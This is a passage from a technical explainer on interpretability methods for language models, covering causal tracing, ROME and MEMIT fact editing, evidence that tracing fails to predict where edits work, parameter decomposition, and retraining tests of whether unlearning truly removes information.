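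The search in Qwen covered 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 feed-forward slices of 2,368 neurons each. It kept the 200 units whose weights had changed most, pasted each one separately and measured how far it moved the model towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions. It then added the strongest units to a set one at a time, rejecting any that hurt performance on a school science test. The final set had 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feed-forward slices.

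A language model then rated written answers to 36 new questions without knowing which condition had produced them.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model, 17 heads pasted | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model, three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bad model, instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

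Pasting the heads repaired most answers. It raised the margin on the medical multiple-choice questions by 8.0 logits, while pasting 17 random units raised it by 1.5. It also raised the margin on science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of its effect was not specific to medicine. In Llama, a similar paste raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. The experimenter got that result after trying 13 values of one search setting, because the value chosen for Qwen had barely worked.

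The experimenter reports that fine-tuning put adapters on the down projections of the feed-forward layers. The successful repair in attention heads is compatible with this, because changed feed-forward layers alter what later heads read. Replacing those heads' outputs with clean ones blocks the bad advice at a point it passes through.

The size of a unit's weight change also failed to predict its effect on the answers, with a rank correlation of −0.167. However, only the 200 units with the largest changes were tested individually, and restricting the range in this way can hide a correlation. The first filter included some attention heads in these 200, so either some layers had no adapter or the adapters changed attention weights too. If every layer's down projection had an adapter and nothing else did, all 224 feed-forward slices would have changed and no head would have reached the top 200.

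The experimenter also averaged the difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts to obtain a direction, then tested removing and adding it on 15 questions. Removing it from the bad model raised safe answers from 1 to 6, with 5 still unsafe. Adding it to the clean model lowered safe answers from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12. Only 2 answers became unsafe, compared with 1 for the random direction. With so few questions, a small real effect could easily go unnoticed.

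The written answers show that adding the direction mostly did not install the behaviour, although by the multiple-choice margin it appears to have done so almost completely. Adding the direction reduced the clean model's margin for safe answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random direction reduced it only to 19.9.

The experimenter attributes this to fine-tuning having rearranged existing directions instead of building a compact new mechanism, which left little to install. But adding a direction can sometimes install a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between tuned and base activations at one layer and added it to the Llama base model. The base model then followed cues on 87% of 120 prompts, compared with 78% for the tuned model. It already had the heads that follow cues, so the direction may only have had to activate them. Without cues, the base model with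 the added direction was 40% accurate, compared with 79% for the tuned model.

Moving weights would be a better test of where the medical fine-tune made its change. An experimenter could remove the adapters from the bad model, or add them to the clean model, one layer at a time. If the adapters did not change the attention weights, copying the clean model's weights into the bad model's 17 heads would have no effect, because both models would already have the same weights there.

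## Tracing facts and editing them

A weight transplant needs a version of the model that lacks the behaviour. Researchers rarely have one for a fact learned in pre-training, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, because the model learned it along with everything else. They can instead hide the subject of the fact from the model and look for the activations that bring the answer back, or write a different answer into chosen weights and check whether the model repeats it. In many studies, researchers treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found where the model stored the fact, but later experiments have undermined that inference.

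### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that starts from a single prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The experimenter then does the following:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
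2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model loses most of the information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation saved in step 1. Everything after that point runs freely.
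4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and repeat for every token and layer.

The recovery is called the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise lowered GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.5, the indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the drop.

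Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 percentage points of the loss, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring it in late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

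The residual stream at layer 15 contains what every earlier layer wrote at that token, so restoring it doesn't show which of those layers matter. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of single attention and feed-forward layers, which had almost no effect. They then restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers of one type together. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

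They also restored the stream at one layer while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer worked, while restoring higher layers still did. Holding the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. This is better evidence than the windows alone that the middle feed-forward layers do something necessary with the subject's name, at least under this kind of noise.

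### What the windows hide

Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so a peak in the trace points to a region rather than a single layer. The window can also exaggerate the peak. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored 3, 5 or 10 feed-forward layers together and compared the peak effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. The peak was weak when they restored only one layer at a time.

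They suggest two explanations. The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone. Restoring all of them may also stop corrupted information from passing from one layer in the window to the next.

Measuring in probabilities can add to the gap. In a hypothetical case with two possible answers, noise leaves the right one 4 logits behind, and restoring either of two layers recovers 2 logits. The probability of the right answer is 0.02 with neither layer restored, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. The joint gain of 0.48 is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, even though the gains in logits add up exactly. Measuring in probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across the combinations they tested, including those that used logit margins.

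Windows also distort the results at the ends of the network. Hase and colleagues point out that with a window of ten, the value plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. This gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers before it. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, the peaks for many facts moved towards the first and last layers.

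The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can replace the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda did this with 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training, though they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak.

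Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the measure. Using noise, Zhang and Nanda found that this token had 1.74 times the total effect of the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured the logit margin.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) says that recent work rarely uses noise. It also notes that replacing one subject with another can't detect components that treat the two alike. For example, swapping two landmarks would not reveal a component that only signals that the answer should be a city.

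### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the middle feed-forward layers store facts. ROME rewrites a single fact by changing one down projection, $W$. It adapts the key-value view by treating the whole pattern of neuron activations that $W$ receives at the last subject token as the key, and the vector that $W$ outputs as the value.

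To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ as the average activation pattern for "Space Needle" after various random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer wrote it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that $\hat W k_*=v_*$, while disturbing its output for other keys as little as possible:

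$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly neurons are active, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Dividing by it shifts the change towards neurons that are usually only weakly active.

Here is a made-up layer with two neurons and two output numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

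The layer currently writes $Wk_*=(1,1)$, so it falls short of the target by $(0,5)$. Since $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,1)$ and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25, $\Lambda=(0,5)/1.25=(0,4)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and $\hat Wk_*=(1,6)$, as intended. A subject that activates only the first, busier neuron now gets $(1,1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. A subject that activates only the second gets $(0,5)$ instead of $(0,1)$, a much larger side effect.

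Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of $\Lambda$. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this regularity can help identify the edited layer. But finding that layer doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. Before editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, where the model's answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

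Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, and the new fact carried over to rephrased prompts most reliably after an edit at layer 18. This pattern roughly matched the average trace, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that middle feed-forward layers store facts about a subject. They also conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one layer is weak evidence that the layer already held the fact.

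### Spreading an edit over six layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended ROME to many facts and several layers with MEMIT, which they described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). They reasoned that an edit can divide the required change among several feed-forward layers because each one adds to the residual stream. In GPT-J, they chose layers 3 to 8 after a tracing experiment.

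MEMIT first computes the change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, reruns the model, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way until layer 8 supplies the remainder. The method sets these roughly equal shares, so they don't show how pre-training distributed the original facts.

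After 10,000 edits, GPT-J rated the new answer as more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME, whose results had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits. For similar subjects, it rated the true answer as more likely in 73.7% of cases with MEMIT, compared with 83.5% before editing. MEMIT edits several layers, but it also edits the facts as a batch, while ROME makes one edit after another, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using several layers.

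### Tracing did not predict where edits work

If a layer is a good place to edit a fact because it stores that fact, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on individual facts instead of averages. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one with a window of five layers, and used ROME to replace it at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. For example, an edit that raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 99%.

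The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Yet many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that are normally edited, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Together they gave 0.948, so the tracing effect explained almost nothing beyond what the choice of layer already did.

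The figure of 0.947 probably depends heavily on the failure at layer 28, since scores at the other layers were so similar. ROME changes what the layer writes at the subject, and because layer 28 is the last layer, no later attention head can carry that change to the position where the model answers. The edit would therefore fail there regardless of where the fact is stored.

Scores near 100% also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But the result was much the same for rephrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and the tracing effect added 2.4 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero.

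To test another possible objection, that every fact is spread so thinly that an edit always hits part of it, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of layer again explained almost all the variation in editing success, with an $R^2$ of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.929.

### How an edit can override a fact

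In the "Sydney" example, the edit to layer 20 outweighed what layers 10 and 12 wrote without changing either layer. ROME could work the same way, because it searches for a vector that makes "Paris" likely and doesn't have to remove whatever supports "Seattle". The edited layer can come before or after the layers that hold the original fact.

Hase and colleagues propose that this kind of override explains their results. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. They acknowledge as a difficulty that layers are not freely interchangeable, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They cite a 2021 study of layer order for this point, but Meng and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that reordering layers changes little.

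Hase and colleagues varied the editing task to look for a kind of edit that tracing predicts the success of. For each task, the table gives the largest increase in $R^2$ that tracing added beyond the choice of layer, among four editing methods.

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Produce a false answer | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Produce the answer the model gives to the noisy prompt | 0.015 |
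| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make the right answer less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make the right answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy subject | Make the right answer more likely | 0.032 |

The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to delete it.

In Fact Forcing, the edit and the trace both aim to restore the right answer on a noisy prompt. The trace measures how far a clean output from some layers can do this, and the edit trains weights to do it. Hase and colleagues compared the five tasks and attribute the stronger link between tracing and editing to the noisy input, because changing only the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference. But the link appeared mainly with ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and with ROME, tracing added only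 0.003.

### The argument from editing to storage

The reasoning that these results undermine has two premises:

1. After an edit to layer 6, the model says that the Space Needle is in Paris.
2. An edit can have this effect only if it replaces the original fact where the model stored it.

If an edit to layer 6 changes where a model says a landmark is, experimenters can establish that effect well by rephrasing the question and checking that the model's answers about other landmarks stay the same. But these checks don't show that the model stored the fact in layer 6, because the edit could have overridden information held elsewhere.

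The second premise fails even if the fact was present in every layer where an edit works, which for GPT-J would mean nearly the whole network. An edit to one layer would leave the copies in all the others untouched, yet the model would still give the new answer. The edit would therefore be overriding those copies, which contradicts the premise.

A more careful version of the argument is that if edits work better in one place than in others, the fact is stored there. Meng and colleagues had this kind of evidence, because edit success and tracing effects both peaked in the middle layers on average. However, two averages can peak in the same place even when the measures are unrelated for individual facts, as they were in GPT-J.

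### Edits at random attention heads

Comparing locations is also unreliable if the edit suits some locations better than others. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrated this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

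Wang and Veitch first repeated that intervention and compared it with the same method applied to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did much better ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$), and intervening on many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. On its own, this would be a localisation result with a proper random control.

They then trained a separate edit for each location, using rank-one adapters on the attention output matrices. They restricted the adapters to writing through the selected heads and trained them to favour true answers over false ones. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as unrestricted adapters did. It often worked just as well at the random heads. The chosen heads' earlier advantage had come from the simpler method, which derived its vectors from the same activations it used to choose the heads.

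Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. The edits at five of these heads matched the unrestricted adapters, and none of the five heads had a particularly accurate classifier.

The other 19 heads did not do as well, so location still made some difference, though not the one the classifiers predicted. The originally chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The result covers only one behaviour in one model, and other language models did the scoring. It is still good evidence that a random control needs an edit trained for the random location, since a vector that suits only the originally chosen heads will make them look special.

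### Knowledge neurons

The same problem arises for single neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used gradients to find the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to a fact in BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words. They called these knowledge neurons, and checked whether amplifying or suppressing their activations made the model express the fact more or less strongly. The test shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that the fact depends on them alone or that no other neurons would work.

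Dai and colleagues also edited facts by writing the new answer's embedding into the weights of the selected neurons. When Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model and 100.0% with ROME. This failure shows that neurons with high gradient scores can be poor places to edit, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because the method was designed for BERT, a different type of model.

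In 2024, Niu and colleagues found that the same editing methods could also change how models express certain grammatical patterns, so success in editing a fact is not evidence of a special store for facts. They concluded that describing feed-forward weights as a store of knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

Later work on neuron-level editing chooses the neurons in other ways. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) tests one such method on GPT-J and two Llama models, and leaves the last few layers unedited because they are closely connected to general language ability.

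### What tracing is still good for

Hase and colleagues think tracing can still answer a different question, namely where information about a fact is available while the model processes a prompt. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens, so tracing seems to have helped with choosing the token even though it didn't help with choosing the layer. Hase and colleagues note that this evidence also comes from averages, and that comparing tokens for individual facts would give stronger evidence.

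Information can be available in a layer's activations without being stored in that layer's weights, because a restored activation also reflects computation in earlier layers. Availability also does not guarantee control. The study of sign errors found that the model with the most clearly located errors was also the hardest to steer.

### When localisation helps

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities can be traced to particular attention heads, and that ablating those heads removes or changes the capability in a targeted way. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because removing a component is a different test from rewriting it. A head whose output is zero can't supply a competing answer, so an override can't explain the result. As with other ablations, though, the heads might only pass on information from elsewhere.

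Training a model to forget something is more like rewriting than ablation, because the trained change can outweigh the original signal instead of removing it, as with SCALPEL. This may be why tracing did not help in Fact Erasure.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that localisation can improve both editing and unlearning. It compares training on components chosen by different localisation methods, and finds that the choice greatly affects how robust the results are. Training the components involved in looking up a fact worked better than training those chosen mainly for their effect on the output. The edits held up better when the form of the question changed, and the original fact was harder to restore by retraining. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so its failure to predict good editing sites doesn't rule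 out success with a method that identifies the lookup components.

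## Tests with a known answer, and retraining after removal

Methods for locating a behaviour often point to different parts of a model, and in an ordinary model nobody knows which answer is right. This has happened with passages that models memorised word for word. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Stoehr and colleagues found larger gradients for memorised text in the lower layers, and one attention head there that was strongly linked to memorisation. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced memorisation by disabling attention in the highest layers. Huang, Yang and Potts found that many short sequences in the preceding text each trigger part of a memorised passage, which suggests that the passage has no single location.

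All of these findings could be true, since a large gradient, a successful ablation and a trigger are evidence for different claims. But some of the methods may be unreliable. To find out, researchers need to test them on models in which they already know where a behaviour is.

### Planting a sequence in chosen weights

In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia built two benchmarks for localisation methods, called INJ and DEL. For INJ, they planted sequences in chosen weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. DEL tests whether removing the neurons that a method selects makes the model forget a sequence, and it has no planted answer. Some of the methods came from network pruning, which looks for units that a model can do without.

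Recall, the share of planted neurons that a method finds, is a natural way to score methods on planted sequences. Suppose an experimenter plants a sequence in 100 of 10,000 neurons, and a method's 100 highest-ranked neurons include 60 of the planted neurons. The recall is 60%, while a random ranking would average 1%.

According to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing those neurons often damaged the memory of other sequences too. A method can therefore find neurons that help memorise a sequence without finding any that serve only that sequence. Superposition would produce this result.

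Recall is also hard to interpret because the experimenter knows which weights changed when the sequence was planted, but not which weights the model needs to reproduce it. A method that selects a frozen attention head is marked wrong even if the model needs that head to reproduce the sequence. Some of the 100 chosen neurons may also have learned nothing useful. If only 80 affect the output, a method that ranks neurons by their effect will find the other 20 only by luck.

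### Confining what a model learns

An experimenter can also control where learning happens throughout training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this with a mask that depends on the training example. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

$$\tilde a=m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\mathrm{stop}(a).$$

The function $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ returns $a$ but blocks the gradient. The two terms add up to $a$, so the mask doesn't change the model's output. But the gradient flows back through this layer only at the entries where $m=1$, so the example can't update the weights that produce the other entries by this route. It can still update later layers, unless the experimenter masks those too.

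An experimenter could route the training updates from all sentences about viruses to 100 neurons and let other text update the whole network. If removing those neurons then removes the model's knowledge of viruses, the routing has worked. This result doesn't show that ordinary training would have put the knowledge in so few neurons, because ordinary gradients reach every weight that affects the loss and nothing prevents a second copy from forming elsewhere.

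Routing does not guarantee that the knowledge stays in the 100 neurons. Sentences about viruses that the experimenter failed to label will update the rest of the network. The rest of the network also receives the 100 neurons' output on every input and can come to rely on it for other purposes, so an ablation still needs the usual test on unrelated text. A routed model is most useful as a positive control, because a localisation method that can't find knowledge confined to 100 known neurons is unlikely to find knowledge that ordinary training has spread more widely.

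### Splitting weights into parts that need not be neurons

Planting and routing both assume that the experimenter has chosen sensible units, such as neurons. Parameter decomposition tries to learn the units from the model. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads the input along $v_c$, writes along $u_c$, and may involve every neuron in the layer. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

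A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights alone give no reason to prefer either version. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced parameter decomposition, notes that singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, can't separate mechanisms in superposition and treats each layer in isolation. Parameter decomposition instead chooses pieces by the effect of removing them.

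Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper with a method called SPD. In simplified form, training works like this:

1. Keep the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix.
2. For each input, use small auxiliary networks to predict how important each piece is, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with $g_c=1$ stays intact, while one with $g_c=0$ may shrink by any amount.
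4. Adjust the pieces and the predictions so that the model's output stays the same, with a penalty on $g_c$ so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

The random numbers matter because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together can hide their effects. Suppose piece A adds 2 to a logit and piece B subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only A lowers it by 2. Under SPD, both pieces count as important.

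This objective handles redundancy less well. If A and B are duplicates, keeping A intact preserves the output whatever happens to B. The penalty is smallest when only one of them counts as important, so the decomposition can leave B unmarked for that input. The model may therefore contain backups even when the decomposition lists few important pieces.

### Known answers in toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks small enough that the answer was largely known. One network compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, and its weight matrix has one column per feature. Given 20 pieces, SPD used five, one for each column, and left the other 15 close to zero. The five pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions, and their lengths averaged 99.3% of the true lengths, compared with about 90% for the earlier method. SPD also succeeded with 40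 features in ten dimensions.

Another network has only 50 neurons but learns to compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ separately for 100 inputs, so each neuron has to help with several functions, and deleting a neuron would damage those functions. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function, and each piece used many neurons.

The answer for the matrix that reads from the neurons was less certain. The earlier method had split it into 100 pieces, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that always acted together, effectively one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know beforehand which was correct, so this part of the experiment is a comparison between methods, not a test against a known answer. They prefer SPD's answer because it reproduces the original network more cleanly.

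The result also depended on the strength of the penalty on $g_c$. When the penalty was too strong, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. The reconstruction worsened too, which would give some warning in a network whose structure is unknown.

A third network had the 50 neurons divided between two layers. SPD found the pieces for each function in both layers, though it slightly overestimated their contributions for reasons that Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. SPD works on one matrix at a time, so they had to group the pieces across layers themselves, which was easy because they knew the functions.

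### A four-layer language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds a search for the most damaging way to shrink the unimportant pieces, and a penalty on pieces that are important too often.

The search guards against a trivial solution in which each training example gets its own invented piece, tuned to give the right output on that example alone, and a leftover piece makes the total match the original weights. Each invented piece would work perfectly with all the others removed, but together they would be only a lookup table. Leaving some of the other pieces partly in place would expose this, because they would interfere with the output.

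VPD split the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 9,972 pieces that the model ever used. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token position. With every piece in place, the decomposed model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Shrinking the unimportant pieces by random amounts raised the loss to 2.84, which the original had reached after about 27% of its training compute. The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour but misses some of what the model learned late in training.

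The decomposition is also fragile. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition but argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because a search can add up tiny interference effects that never matter in practice.

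One of their examples directly compares single and joint removal. After the text `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. The two largest direct contributions to this prediction come from one piece in the layer 2 down projection and one in the layer 3 down projection.

| Removed | Probability of `>` | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| One piece | 0.158 | −1.67 |
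| The other piece | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

The log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, are calculated here from the published probabilities. Removing the pieces separately lowers them by 1.86 and 1.32, a total of 3.18, and removing both together lowers them by 3.22. The effects on this prompt are almost exactly additive, so the prediction is spread over the two pieces and neither acts as a backup for the other.

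A set of 14 pieces was enough to predict `>` when the experimenters removed the rest. The same set failed completely when an adversarial search determined how much of the other pieces remained. Whether the set was enough therefore depended on how the other pieces were disabled, as it does for whole components.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one of the six pieces they had found in the down projection of layer 2 that respond to emoticons. This piece responds to an emoticon's first character, and they changed what it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, although a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The edit is another override, because rewriting one of the six pieces was enough to change the answer.

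### Decomposition in larger models

In September 2026, the largest model with any part decomposed in this way appears to have been Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, one down projection in Gemma-2-2B, and all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small.

Cao and colleagues' method, ASPD, trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's. It also ties each piece to a feature of the residual stream and uses the piece only when that feature is active. This makes training easier in deep models. But ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because they found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Its pieces are therefore weaker candidates for the model's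 actual mechanisms than pieces that meet both requirements.

To test whether the pieces had a clear meaning, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four text samples that activated one piece and one sample that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For pieces from Qwen, the language model was right 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD. For pieces from GPT-2 small, it was right 68% of the time with ASPD and 37% with VPD. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves on single matrices, so the comparison doesn't show how well VPD would do if its developers tuned it for a larger model.

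The name-completion task in GPT-2 small served as a partial check on ASPD, since earlier work had already described the heads involved. ASPD identified pieces inside those heads that respond to repeated names, and removing one pair of query and key pieces largely suppressed the attention pattern that earlier work had reported. This agreement is encouraging, but the earlier description also came from interventions on the trained model, so it is less certain than an answer the experimenter built in.

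### Retraining to find hidden information

A model that stops giving an answer after a removal may have lost the information, or it may still have it but no longer use it. A little retraining can help distinguish these cases. If training on related data quickly restores the answer, some of the information may have survived.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

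$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not have differed in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used retraining to approximate it. They divided facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help with others. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, then retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the retraining data did not contain the tested facts, any that the model recovered were presumably still in the weights.

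The facts included the years of historical events, questions from the MMLU exam and questions about hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: training the model away from the right answers, training it on wrong ones, and disrupting its internal activations on the relevant text. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

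For facts from pre-training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In one test on historical dates, stronger unlearning reduced accuracy on other material to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

The recovery rate includes correct guesses. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so if the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% is far above that, but it doesn't mean that 88% of the facts survived.

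Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. Rephrasing a question, or adding five examples to the prompt, could increase accuracy more than tenfold. Rephrasing doesn't change the weights, so where it increased accuracy, the model must still have had some of the information.

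### Controls for relearning

Fast relearning does not prove by itself that the knowledge survived removal. Retraining might teach a model the question format, improve its guesses or help it reason to answers it never stored. An experimenter therefore needs to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the tested facts.

Deeb and Roger did this with random birth years for invented people. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on all the groups except the test group. The highest accuracy they could get on the test group was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on some birthdays evidently does not teach a model many of the others.

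The facts from pre-training have no such control, because that would require a comparable model trained without them. The risk is probably greatest for MMLU, where general ability can help with some questions. It is smaller for exact dates, although a model may be able to narrow down the decade of an event.

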